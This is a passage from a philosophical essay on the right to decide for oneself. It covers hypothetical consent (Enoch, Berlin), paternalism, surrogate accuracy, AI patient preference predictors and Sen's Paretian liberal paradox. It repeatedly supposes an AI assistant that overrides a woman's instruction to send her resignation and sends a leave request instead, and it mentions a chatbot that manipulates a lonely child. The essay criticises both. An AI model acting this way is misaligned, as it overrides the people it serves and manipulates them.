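It therefore matters which of the three the right protects. Other people can estimate the woman's true preferences, so if the right protected only those, a good enough estimate would satisfy it without her doing anything, and her immunity against replacement would mean nothing. If the right protected every choice absolutely, a vegetarian's friends would have to let him eat the beef wrap he picked up by mistake. The most workable combination is probably to let her choice settle the matter once it is voluntary enough, and to treat her preferences as reasons to warn her, ask questions or briefly wait. Grill treats no component as decisive and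 doubts there is a principled way to balance them.

He also recommends helping people's choices and preferences match more often, for example through education. An assistant should be careful with this advice. If it steered the woman into staying at the hospital and then taught her to like it, her choice and preferences would match, but both the steering and the teaching would violate her claim.

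### Children and people with dementia

A right to reflect and decide seems to exclude people who cannot do so, but whether it does depends partly on what rights are. On the will theory, associated with H. L. A. Hart, a right-holder controls someone else's duty and can enforce or waive it. On the interest theory, associated with Joseph Raz, a person has a right if some aspect of her well-being is important enough to place others under a duty. Grill points out that neither theory specifies which will or interest is relevant. For example, no one has a will-based or interest-based right that protects walking unawares into an empty lift shaft.

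A four-year-old cannot waive or enforce a duty, so a strict will theorist has to say that she has no rights, even if adults have duties concerning her. A more flexible will theorist may let her parents exercise rights for her. The interest theory handles her case better. If a company's chatbot exploits her loneliness to keep her talking, the company wrongs *her*, because she has an important interest in not being manipulated. But she can hold this claim without having the power to decide where she goes to school. The interest theory does not easily give her that power, since having the final say might be bad for her.

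She also has an interest in having that power later. Feinberg thinks parents should keep as many of a child's major options open as they can until she is old enough to choose. Darwall accepts that parents may consider only a young child's welfare when they make her eat something healthy, but he notes that treating children as having authority slightly before they do can help them acquire it. An assistant for children could do the same by letting them decide small matters and explaining its reasons on larger ones.

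Dementia is different because the person once had the power and may have used it. Margo settled the matter while she was competent by signing a directive refusing treatment. A will theorist can regard the directive as binding, but unless she appointed someone to act for her, nobody can now release the doctors from it. An interest theorist has to weigh her earlier wish for a certain kind of life against her present enjoyment, which is the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser again. It is implausible under either theory that Margo can now settle a question about antibiotics that she does not understand. She can still choose which novel to pick up, and under the interest theory she has a claim not to be tricked.

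The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists can judge people non-autonomous with respect to one decision or as a whole. Judging each decision separately weakens the objection, because few people are incapable of deciding anything. But it also gives influence to whoever sets the standard. A company could take away the woman's power without openly denying that she has it, by treating late hours and religious enthusiasm as signs of incapacity. Feinberg warns against inferring incapacity from an unusual choice, which he thinks may be saintly, adventurous, or just odd.

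### If there is no settled preference to protect

If different ways of reflecting would lead the woman to different conclusions, she may have no single set of reflective preferences. A right to have them count would then seem to have no content.

One reply is that the right protects the individual's act of reflecting rather than a result that exists beforehand. Similarly, people have the right to vote even if they haven't yet made up their minds. On this reading, indeterminacy strengthens the case for her immunity. If nothing yet fixes the answer, a forecaster can't know it better than she does, and someone has to settle it. Akhlaghi's idea that people partly make themselves through their choices gives a reason for her to be the one who does.

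The reply depends heavily on the claim against corruption. An assistant that asked the woman leading questions every evening could let her do all the thinking and still determine her conclusion. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people who gave reasons for an opinion that the researchers had falsely attributed to them moved further towards it. Saying that such influence corrupts reflection requires a standard for good reflection, and disagreement about that standard helped create the indeterminacy.

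The standard doesn't have to settle every case, though. On almost any view, lies, threats and concealed sales targets corrupt reflection, and a right that ruled out only these influences would still be substantial. It would be harder to apply in borderline cases, such as a persuasive novel or a charismatic friend, where the woman might have no clear complaint.

The reply is also limited because she may not value the process very much. Someone choosing a pension fund usually wants a good fund and would happily skip the thinking. The reply is most persuasive for decisions in which working out the answer is part of living one's own life, such as whether to join a religious community. For the pension fund, the right is valuable mainly because it lets her delegate the choice.

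### Handing the decision to an AI

If the woman tells an assistant to choose her insurance and can cancel the instruction at any time, she has used her power without giving it up. It is harder to say whether she could give it up permanently, for example by agreeing to follow the assistant's decisions about her work and friendships for life.

Feinberg's theory suggests that a person's right to have her endorsement count includes the right to stop it from counting. Canada's parliament could vote to join the United States, and other countries would violate Canadian sovereignty if they prevented it. A sovereign person can likewise give up her sovereignty if she does so voluntarily. Feinberg applies this even to a person who sells himself into slavery for ten million dollars to fund medical research.

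Mill disagreed about slavery. He thought a person's choice is evidence that she finds a situation at least bearable, but once she cannot leave, her staying is no longer evidence of anything. Feinberg thinks this mistakenly ties the right to her good, but he reaches a similar practical result. He argues that a state that refuses to enforce a slavery contract is only declining to provide a legal service, and people can still live in obedience to someone else. The state has good reasons to refuse, since enforcement would require manhunts and prosecutions of people who helped the slave escape. Similarly, the law could let the woman obey her assistant in everything while refusing to make the arrangement irrevocable, and developers could always leave users a way out without violating anyone's sovereignty.

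Feinberg also holds that no one can give away her responsibility for what she does. A slave who kills on his master's orders is still responsible for the killing. If the assistant tells the woman to cheat her mother and she does it, she cannot defend herself by saying she had handed over her decisions to it.

Temporary commitments are more common. Feinberg imagines a man who asks a friend to wake him at five and ignore his protests. The friend should follow the earlier request, because the man was thinking clearly when he made it and is half asleep when he objects. If the earlier and later choices are equally voluntary, Feinberg's theory tends to favour the earlier one, though he says this conclusion needs testing against harder cases. On this view, if Alice told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and gave up the right to cancel that instruction, she could not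 cancel it later. This is less attractive when software enforces the instruction indefinitely and without exception. A designer might compromise by letting her cancel after a delay, which would stop most impulsive orders but still let her act on a lasting change of mind.

A waiver also has to be something the person does. Some Claude users in the study by Sharma and colleagues systematically handed over their moral judgements, but they may never have decided to make that a policy. Feinberg requires a forfeiture to be voluntary and informed, so a company cannot treat years of dependent use as proof that someone gave up her right.

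### Decisions that affect other people

Hardly any decision affects only one person, so premise 1 would cover almost nothing if every effect on others counted. Feinberg excludes indirect effects. His example is a bachelor who works hard every day and drinks himself into a stupor every evening. The man could be doing something more useful or improving himself, his colleagues are sad about him, and he sets a bad example to those who know about his drinking. Feinberg considers these effects indirect, so he leaves the drinking within the man's own sphere. By analogy, he observes that it would be absurd for one country to invade another for making it sad or failing to stimulate the world economy.

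By this test, the woman still decides whether to resign, even though her parents will be sad and the hospital will lose an experienced accountant. If her mother depends on her wages, the decision also affects her mother's interests directly. It may be possible to divide the decision, so that the woman chooses whether to go and her mother has a claim to continued support or enough notice to make other arrangements. But sometimes the parts cannot be separated, because the woman cannot enter a community that forbids private income and keep paying her mother's rent. Feinberg accepts that some cases are unclear, and says that the distinction is still usable, like the one between night and day.

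A more serious problem for the immunity is that someone has to decide the unclear cases. Each person could put almost anything inside her own sphere if she drew its boundary herself, but she would be back to home rule if a majority could redraw it whenever it liked. When Amartya Sen introduced formal rights into social choice theory, he took the boundary as given by assigning each person certain pairs of options over which her preference is decisive.

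The scope of the right also depends on whether the decision is about one person's life or about a system that everyone uses. An assistant's default way of talking about resignation affects millions of people, and no single user has a special claim to settle it. Whether the assistant sends this woman's letter is much closer to her own business. A developer could let the public help choose the default and still let each user override it for herself.

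## Whether others may decide what a person would endorse

Suppose the assistant predicts that the woman, given a few calm months, would choose a year's leave over resigning. She has told it to send her resignation at midnight. It sends the hospital a request for leave instead, and by spring she agrees that leave was the better choice. The prediction was correct, but she did not make the decision. If she has an immunity against being replaced as the decision-maker, the company that built the assistant to do this has violated it. Yet doctors treat unconscious patients every day based on what they would want, and most people think this respects them. An account of the right has to make sense of both cases.

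### Ruling people through their "real" selves

The political theorist Isaiah Berlin (1959), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, distinguished two senses of freedom. Someone has negative freedom to the extent that nobody obstructs her, and positive freedom to the extent that she is her own master. Berlin thought the wish for self-mastery was harmless at first, but that it could come to justify controlling the person who has it. If I can be a slave to my passions, then I seem to have a higher self that should rule and a lower self that should obey. Somebody else may claim to know what my higher self wants. They may even identify that self with a church, a state or a nation, which then disciplines its members in the name of their freedom.

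Berlin accepted that it is sometimes right to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. A ruler who says this admits that he is overriding them. The danger comes when he also claims that their "real" selves already want what they are resisting, because he can then deny that he is coercing them and see no need to justify it. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

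This objection holds even if the forecast is correct. If the developer tells the woman that its assistant withheld her letter because she was likely to regret sending it, she can dispute the reason and demand an apology, but telling her that the assistant carried out her real decision leaves her no grounds for complaint. Berlin conceded that people could abuse negative freedom in the same way, by protecting only the "real" man within from interference, and his claim that positive freedom lends itself to this more easily was historical. So his argument shows that a correct forecast is not a choice, but it leaves open whether acting on the forecast can ever be justified.

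### Agreement that nobody gave

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) examines two reasons for thinking that hypothetical consent cannot stand in for actual consent. One comes from Ronald Dworkin, who criticised the use of imaginary contracts in political philosophy. On this view, consent is a power that has no effect until someone uses it, so a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. Enoch compares it to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water if things had been different.

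The other objection is that hypothetical consent does no work. Applied to an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion, it runs as follows:

1. Doctors may give her blood because she would consent if she were conscious.
2. She would consent because she wants to live and has things left to do.
3. If one fact holds because of another, and that one because of a third, the first holds because of the third.
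4. So doctors may give her blood because she wants to live and has things left to do.
5. So her hypothetical consent plays no part in justifying the transfusion.

Enoch is willing to grant everything up to step 4 but rejects step 5. He compares the case to chemistry, where several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. Solubility may still best explain what the substance does in an organism, since any of those structures would have had the same effect. Similarly, the patient might agree out of fear of death, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor only needs to know that she would agree, whatever her reason.

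He thinks this reply works less well when the imagined condition is that the person is rational. Asking what she would accept if she were rational may just be asking what there is good reason to accept, in which case her agreement adds nothing. This matters for forecasts of reflective preferences, because predicting what she would say "if she thought about it properly" relies on the designer's idea of proper thinking, whereas predicting what she would say "if she were awake" leaves her values unchanged.

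Enoch varies the patient to find out when hypothetical consent matters. Some patients refuse the transfusion, or would refuse it, because they are afraid of needles, and others because they are Christian Scientists whose faith, in his example, forbids it. The table shows which of the two sides of autonomy he thinks are at stake if doctors give the transfusion anyway.

| Patient | Having the last word | Living by deep commitments |
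|---|---|---|
| Conscious, refuses from fear of needles | at stake | not at stake |
| Conscious, refuses on religious grounds | at stake | at stake |
| Unconscious, would refuse from fear of needles | not in the same way | not at stake |
| Unconscious, would refuse on religious grounds | not in the same way | at stake |
| Unconscious, would agree | not in the same way | not at stake |

Enoch is confident that doctors may treat an unconscious patient who would agree to treatment, and one who would refuse it out of a fear of needles. He is unsure about the other three cases but sure that treating a believer is more troubling than treating someone with a phobia. The phobic patient may see his fear as a nuisance, while the believer identifies with her faith, so overriding it is an assault on her self. An unconscious believer and an unconscious phobic patient would both refuse, so doctors could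 not tell the cases apart by predicting only the patients' answers.

Enoch attacks subjectivists for idealising but defends hypothetical consent, and he applies the same test to both. Idealising is legitimate if it serves the purpose for which people cared about the actual thing. Hypothetical consent can therefore serve the purpose of actual consent when actual consent matters because it keeps a person's life in line with her commitments, but not when it matters because the decision is hers. For example, if Enoch's daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass the salt after he has insisted on having it, it is irrelevant that he would have decided differently under other conditions.

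The woman's right, as a power and an immunity, is mainly a right to make the final decision, so correctly predicting what she would endorse does not satisfy it. Even if she is asleep when the request for leave goes out, she differs from the unconscious patients because she has already given an instruction and the assistant could wait until she wakes up.

In another example, which Enoch takes from Japa Pallikkathayil, a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Correctly predicting that he would say yes doesn't make it all right to take the book, because whether he would agree if asked is a different question from whether he would mind your not asking. Likewise, the woman might agree to the year's leave if her assistant suggested it, but be furious to learn that it had gone ahead on the assumption that she would agree.

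### Paternalism by her standards or by other people's

Someone might override the woman for her own good for very different reasons. Her assistant might withhold the letter because resigning conflicts with what she has always cared about, or because most people think it foolish to give up a secure job. Ben-Moshe (2023) builds a theory on this difference in *Internal and External Paternalism*. In internal paternalism, the paternalist considers a person's judgement mistaken by the standard of what that person would judge under suitable conditions. In external paternalism, the paternalist uses some other standard, such as the values of the person's society.

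Ben-Moshe's main example is Mr. R., a father of three who is thrown from a horse and will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, with full capacity to decide, he asks for the ventilator to be disconnected. Two years earlier he had told his wife that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern argues that the trauma has distorted who he is and that the hospital should refuse. Ben-Moshe contrasts her with a physician who gives blood to an unwilling Jehovah's Witness because society considers religious beliefs mistaken.

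The internal standard can give conflicting answers, depending on whether it refers to a person's "true" self or her "ideal" self. Her true self consists of her settled core values, and the evidence for it is usually in her past. Her ideal self is her present self with more imagination or more coherent judgements, and the evidence for it concerns what she might come to think. The woman's emails from nine years at the hospital might show how much she values her colleagues, while a forecast of her view next spring might predict that she will favour leaving them anyway.

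Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify, but he sees that a patient may resent forced treatment just as much when people impose it in the name of his better self. He therefore requires that the patient be able to come to accept the standard by deliberating, and not only after a blow to the head or a conversion that bypasses his reason. The interference should leave his ability to deliberate intact, and it should eventually end. If Mr. R. talks the matter through over an extended period and still prefers to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants.

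That last condition separates the proposal from the practice Berlin feared, because it lets the patient prove the forecast wrong. Even with this condition, Mr. R. loses the last word for as long as the hospital delays. Ben-Moshe argues that internal paternalism can make people more autonomous, but in Enoch's terms this is true only of autonomy in the sense of living by one's commitments. Mr. R.'s earlier statement is also weaker evidence than it looks, since he made it without knowing what paralysis is like, just as Margo signed her directive without knowing what dementia would be like for her.

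Ben-Moshe says physicians who act in this way should know the patient's values well (directly or through relatives), deliberate with him at length, and be wary of imposing their own. An assistant with years of messages might have a lot of information about the woman's values, but it is much harder for her, or anyone else, to check whether it is free of its developer's values.

### How well families predict

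Medicine already relies on other people to predict what patients who cannot speak for themselves would want. When such a patient has left no usable advance directive, doctors commonly turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who should follow the standard of substituted judgement by choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* contrasts this with the best-interests standard, under which the surrogate should choose what would most promote the patient's well-being. According to *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, substituted judgement combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that others should act on the answer.

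David Shalowitz and his co-authors tested the factual part in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review of 16 studies. The studies asked patients whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation in imagined situations, and separately asked each surrogate to guess the patient's answer. In one situation, the patient is in a coma after a major stroke, is unlikely to recover, and their heart stops. The review covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates guessed correctly 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

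The evidence on whether discussion improves accuracy is mixed, however. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median agreement of 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent. It includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were noticeably more accurate.

Percentages like these can overstate surrogates' accuracy when nearly everybody wants the same thing. Another study, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surveyed 200 pairs about treatments for stroke. In the easiest scenario, surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug 96 per cent of the time. But only five patients would have refused it, and surrogates identified one of them. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.18 for this scenario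 and slightly below zero for another. Accurate prediction matters most for people who want something unusual, and surrogates were worst at identifying them.

All these studies compare a surrogate's guess with what a healthy or at least competent person says about an imagined illness, so they cannot show what that person would choose once ill. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, suspect that surrogates do even worse in real cases, when they are grieving and under stress.

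They also compared surrogates with a simple rule, based on opinion research, that uses no information about the individual patient except the prognosis. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they do not. On the scenarios where a comparison was possible, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent.

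If the right to decide for someone belonged to whoever could best predict their choices, a husband would have no better claim than a simple prediction rule. In *Substituted Judgment*, Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008) conclude from the evidence that this practice of deciding as the patient would has an unsound moral basis. That seems too strong, since an unreliable guess may still be the best anyone can do. But families' authority must rest partly on something other than accuracy, such as the patient's wish for them to decide. Surrogates seem to agree. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported using predictive algorithms, but a common theme was that surrogates should decide how treatment decisions are made.

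### A model trained on one patient

The idea of using an algorithm grew out of that simple rule. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, attitudes and treatment wishes, and use the results to estimate what a similar patient would want. Critics objected that this uses the wrong kind of evidence, because what people of the patient's age and religion tend to want may have nothing to do with her reasons.

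Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose to meet this objection by training a language model on the individual. Developers would begin with a general model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised body of text. Here the text would come from the patient:

- emails, blog posts and social media activity
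- earlier treatment decisions in her health records
- answers to questionnaires about imagined illnesses
- choices in experiments that make her trade one thing she values against another.

If the patient had left too little material, the developers could add answers from her relatives. They could give the medical material more weight by training the model on it more often than on, say, her shopping history. Doctors could then ask the model which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to make the decision.

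The last of these responds to another objection, that patients care about the process as well as the result. Some would want a daughter to decide for them even if she chose wrongly and a machine would have chosen correctly. Earp and colleagues reply that the model could predict these preferences too. This is circular if the question is whether to use the model at all, because doctors would have to consult it to learn whether the patient would object to its use. Asking the patient in advance is much better. Under the proposal, she would ideally give permission herself, but a surrogate could give it instead, and a surrogate's permission is no evidence that she has accepted the method.

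Personal data also only partly solve the problem of evidence. Ten years of the woman's emails about invoices and her mother's hip may contain nothing about ventilators. A model given these emails will still produce an answer based on patterns in what other people have written, possibly in her style. Relatives' answers may not fill the gap. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that relatives did not predict a person's life-story narrative accurately enough to guide end-of-life decisions.

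*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents the objection to the personalised predictor, or P4, as a dilemma. Such a dilemma might arise because, if the patient wrote down what she wanted, her doctors can read it, and if she didn't, her other writings may not reveal it. The predictor is most promising in cases between these, where she left many scattered hints that no relative has time to collect.

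Another limit is that preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Even a perfect record of such a patient's past preferences would mislead her doctors, though a relative's memory of them would be no better.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the proponents answer the published criticisms they know of. They grant that some have weight but deny that they are reasons not to develop the system. When Earp and colleagues proposed the system, they knew of nobody who had built or tested one. Their claim that it would probably outperform surrogates was therefore a prediction based on other uses of language models.

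### Survey answers and considered judgement

Those other uses mostly concern how people write. Earp and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned on the published work of three of them, which seemed to adopt their style and the kinds of reasons they give. Another model, fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, produced answers to new questions convincingly similar to his own. Few patients have published as much as Dennett, and a model can imitate someone's writing without correctly predicting what she would choose.

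A larger study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), looked at people's answers instead of their prose. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. So if someone gave the same answer both times to 80 per cent of the questions, a simulation with that score would match 68 per cent of her answers, not 85 per cent.

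How closely a person's answers match her own two weeks later is a sensible benchmark for predicting survey answers, because no forecast can be expected to agree with her more than she agrees with herself. But her second set of answers is no more considered than her first. The simulation is meant to predict what she says when asked, and her reflective preference may be the opposite. A system could predict very accurately that the woman will ask for her resignation letter tonight without being able to predict what she would think in April.

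To test predictions of considered judgement, researchers would have to record a forecast, keep it from the person, give her time and information, and then compare it with her conclusion. They would also need to concentrate on people who changed their minds, since a forecast that nobody ever changes their mind would be right about the others. The system must not act on its forecast during the test. If it had already arranged her leave, her later approval might be a result of having taken it, just as the converted Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories was a result of his conversion. If different ways of reflecting would lead her to different conclusions, there may be no correct forecast.

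### When a forecast could serve the right

A forecast of what a person would endorse can still be useful to her, most clearly when nobody can reach her and the decision cannot wait. If she is unconscious and needs a blood transfusion, somebody has to decide, and going by her values is better than going by the doctor's. She keeps her authority over the decision, so the doctor should do only what the emergency requires and let her decide the rest when she wakes. An emergency like this does not justify an AI assistant deciding for someone when it could wait until morning and ask her.

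A person may also have authorised others to act on predictions of what she would want. If a hospital worker tells her assistant to accept or decline shifts according to what it thinks she would want, its predictions carry out her decision. The assistant's authority extends only as far as her instruction, so permission to manage her shifts does not cover her resignation. A clause in the terms of service that she never read hardly counts as permission for either. Because the power to decide is hers, she can also settle whether predictions should be used at all, which a prediction cannot settle. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in an advance directive whether they would rather have a chosen surrogate or a predictor decide for them.

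The remaining condition is that she can overrule the forecast. On its own, this is the weakest of the three, because people fail to object for many reasons, including not having noticed. It protects her only if she learns about the forecast before the assistant acts on it and has time to reject it. The assistant meets that standard if it places a draft request for leave beside the resignation letter and sends whichever one she picks. It fails if it has already sent the request to her manager, even if the hospital would let her withdraw it, because her manager then knows that she is thinking of leaving.

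## When individual rights conflict with unanimous preferences

When only one person has a right to the last word, an assistant can respect it by acting on her decision. But when several people have such rights, exercising them can lead to a result that they all like less than another available one. The economist Amartya Sen, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), showed that a very wide class of rules for combining preferences cannot rule out this conflict. He started from the complaint that majority voting is illiberal because it lets nosy neighbours decide whether you have pink walls or sleep on your back. His theorem shows that even a rule of acting on other people's preferences only when everybody agrees, so that nobody can be outvoted, can conflict with a very small amount of individual liberty.

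### Sen's theorem

The theorem concerns rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a social ranking. It sets three conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The Pareto condition: if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the rule ranks *x* above *y*.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options. A person is decisive over *x* and *y* if the rule ranks them as she does, whatever anyone else prefers.

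No rule satisfies all three. The only consistency required of the social ranking is that it contain no cycles, because a cycle can leave every option beaten by another.

Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two men called Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it (*p*), Lewd reads it (*l*) or nobody does (*n*). Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it, so he ranks the options *n*, *p*, *l*. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would prefer that Prude read it and learn from it, so he ranks them *p*, *l*, *n*. Each man's own preference settles the choice between him reading the book and nobody reading it.

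| Options compared | What settles the comparison | Social ranking |
|---|---|---|
| *n* and *p* | Prude's right, and he prefers *n* | *n* above *p* |
| *l* and *n* | Lewd's right, and he prefers *l* | *l* above *n* |
| *p* and *l* | the Pareto condition, since both prefer *p* | *p* above *l* |

The result is a cycle in which *l* beats *n*, *n* beats *p*, and *p* beats *l*. If society respects both rights, Lewd reads the book, although both men would prefer that Prude read it. If society follows their unanimous preference instead, Prude reads a book that he thinks nobody should read.

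The general proof works in the same way. Let person 1 be decisive over *x* and *y*, and person 2 over *z* and *w*. If these are four different options, suppose the two people rank them as follows, from best to worst:

- person 1: *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*
- person 2: *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*

Person 1's right puts *x* above *y*. Both prefer *y* to *z*, so the Pareto condition puts *y* above *z*. Person 2's right puts *z* above *w*, and both prefer *w* to *x*, which completes the cycle. If the two pairs have one option in common, the rankings in the book example produce a cycle, with *n* as the common option. If both people are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it. Adding more people doesn't remove the problem, because they might all share person 1's ranking, and unrestricted domain requires the rule to work in that case too.

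The conflict remains even when the rights are weaker. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of slides named after Sen's article, gives a version in which each right works in only one direction. Person 1 can put *x* above *y* but not the reverse, and person 2 can put *z* above *w*. The impossibility holds as long as *x* and *z* are different options, and so are *y* and *w*. The conflict can therefore arise even if Prude's only right is to refuse the book.

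### Whether reflection removes the conflict

The theorem applies however people arrived at their rankings. If Prude and Lewd thought for a year and still ranked the options as before, their reflective preferences would form the same cycle. Reflection can help only if it eliminates some combinations of rankings that the rule would otherwise have to handle.

The combinations of preferences that cause trouble involve people who care more about each other's affairs than their own. In the four-option proof, person 1 ranks *w* first and *z* last, although the choice between them belongs to person 2, and ranks the two options that are his own business next to each other in the middle. Julian Blau called such people meddlers. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for social choice than on people coming to respect each other's personal choices.

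Sen developed this idea in 1976, and Suzumura (2007) sets out the details in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*. It relies on a distinction between having a preference and wanting it to count in a social decision. Prude may still wish that Lewd wouldn't read the book but think that this wish should not settle the matter, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a craving he does not want to act on. A "liberal" person in this sense asks others to count only his preferences that are compatible with everyone's choices within their own spheres. The two rights put *l* above *n* and *n* above *p*. If Prude is liberal, he keeps his preference not to read the book himself and withdraws the others. There is then no unanimous preference for *p* over *l* that counts, and Lewd gets the book.

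One liberal person is enough to resolve the conflict, even in a large society, because the Pareto condition applies only when everybody agrees. He doesn't have to give up any preference about his own sphere. But his tolerance may not determine the outcome. In the four-option case, the rights put *x* above *y* and *z* above *w* but don't determine how the two pairs compare. The ranking can be completed in thirteen ways, and Suzumura shows that the choice can be *x*, *z* or a tie between them, depending on which ranking the liberal uses and who is liberal. He also allows for a "passive" liberal, who wants to be tolerant but doesn't know which of his preferences conflict with other people's rights, and so leaves a well-informed umpire to work it out. An AI system might do this job well, but it would then be deciding which of a person's preferences count.

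Reflection could also make people less tolerant. After a year's thought, Prude might conclude that the book corrupts its readers and that he has a duty to protect Lewd from it. Knowing more about Lewd might strengthen this conviction. Stipulating that proper reflection always ends in respect for other people's choices would build a liberal conclusion into the idealisation.

Even if reflection reliably made people tolerant, each person's rights would still depend on other people's tolerance. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* examines Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which people are unfree if others have the power to interfere with them at will, even if those others choose not to. It argues that freedom in this sense is formally very similar to Sen's and leads to a version of the same paradox. It also argues that restricting the permitted preferences does not easily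 solve the problem. This seems correct, because a right that lasts only as long as the neighbours are tolerant is closer to Feinberg's home rule than to sovereignty.

### When rights conflict with each other

Sen gave each person a right over only one pair of options. A right over the colour of your own walls would normally cover more, since you should be able to choose white over yellow whatever colour your neighbour has. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that these broader rights can conflict with each other even without the Pareto condition.

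Suppose Ann wants her bedroom walls to match Bob's, Bob wants his to differ from hers, and each has the right to decide their own colour. If both have white walls, Bob would change his to yellow. Ann would then change hers to yellow, Bob would go back to white, and Ann would follow him. Each of the four combinations loses to another, so a rule that respects both rights cannot choose any of them. Gibbard and Michael Farrell found that rights can all be respected together, whatever people's preferences are, only if they contain no loop of this kind. Suzumura calls such rights coherent. Sen's rights in the book example are coherent, and the conflict arises only when the Pareto condition is added.

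Gibbard then tried a weaker right. Ann can insist on white only if she prefers white for her own walls whatever colour Bob chooses. In the matching case neither of them has an unconditional preference, so neither can insist on a colour. These weaker rights don't conflict with each other, but they can conflict with the Pareto condition. Suppose Ann prefers white for her own walls but cares more that Bob's are white. Bob prefers yellow for his own but cares more that Ann's are yellow. Their rights give Ann white walls and Bob yellow ones, but both would prefer Ann to have yellow walls and Bob white ones.

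As Suzumura notes, Fine had already seen that Sen's paradox resembles the prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both act selfishly than if they both cooperate. If Ann and Bob have the same right to choose, each may be willing to give it up if the other does the same in return.

### Waiving a right

Gibbard's final proposal allows such exchanges, in keeping with the view that people may use their rights or bargain them away. A person waives her right to *x* over *y* if using it would let other people's rights, or a unanimous preference, lead to something she likes no better than *y*. If Ann has yellow walls and Bob has white, Ann could use her right to make hers white, but Bob could then use his right to make his yellow, and she likes that less than where she started. She therefore waives her right, Bob waives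 his for the same reason, and both end up with the colour they like less for their own walls. In the book example, Prude waives his right to refuse because if he refused, Lewd would read the book, so Prude reads it.

Gibbard proved that rights of this kind are compatible with the Pareto condition for every combination of rankings. Suzumura finds the result hard to accept, because it assigns people bedroom walls in a colour they unconditionally dislike. This objection is not decisive, since Ann and Bob both prefer the overall outcome and might well have agreed to it. But Gibbard's rule doesn't require their agreement. It treats a right as waived if their rankings imply that waiving it would be prudent. If waiving a right requires an act by the person who holds it, this is only a forecast of a waiver, with the same weakness as an assistant's forecast that the woman would choose a year's leave.

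The proposal is also sensitive to how the waiver is defined. On Gibbard's definition, Ann waives her right even if she would end up as well off as before. Jerry Kelly thought she should waive it only if she would end up worse off. Suzumura proved that no rule covering every combination of rankings can satisfy Kelly's version, even without the Pareto condition.

An actual bargain would respect the right better, because Ann would be using her control over her own walls to get something she wants more. But it would need enforcing, because once Bob has painted his walls white, Ann has a reason to paint hers white too, and somebody would have to inspect her bedroom to stop her. Lewd would find it even harder to check that Prude was really reading the book.

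### Removing options before the ranking

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) thought people first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining options. He therefore rejected the idea that rights determine part of a social ranking. If Prude refuses the book, *p* is no longer available, and if Lewd takes it, neither is *n*. Only *l* remains, so there is nothing to rank. In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, Sugden (1985) counts himself and Nozick among the critics who think Sen's theorem relies on a misleading picture of liberty.

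*On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) quotes at length a related criticism by Farrell. He thought a liberal would say that there is "no social choice to be made" between two situations that differ only in something private to one person. On his view, society should group together situations that differ only in private matters, choose among the groups, and leave people to settle those private matters themselves.

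On these views, Prude and Lewd may still both prefer *p*, but their agreement gives nobody the authority to bring it about. The Pareto condition no longer applies to all outcomes. It applies at most to those that remain after people have exercised their rights. This seems a small loss in the book example, but it would be larger if both men cared a great deal about what they unanimously preferred and had no way to bargain.

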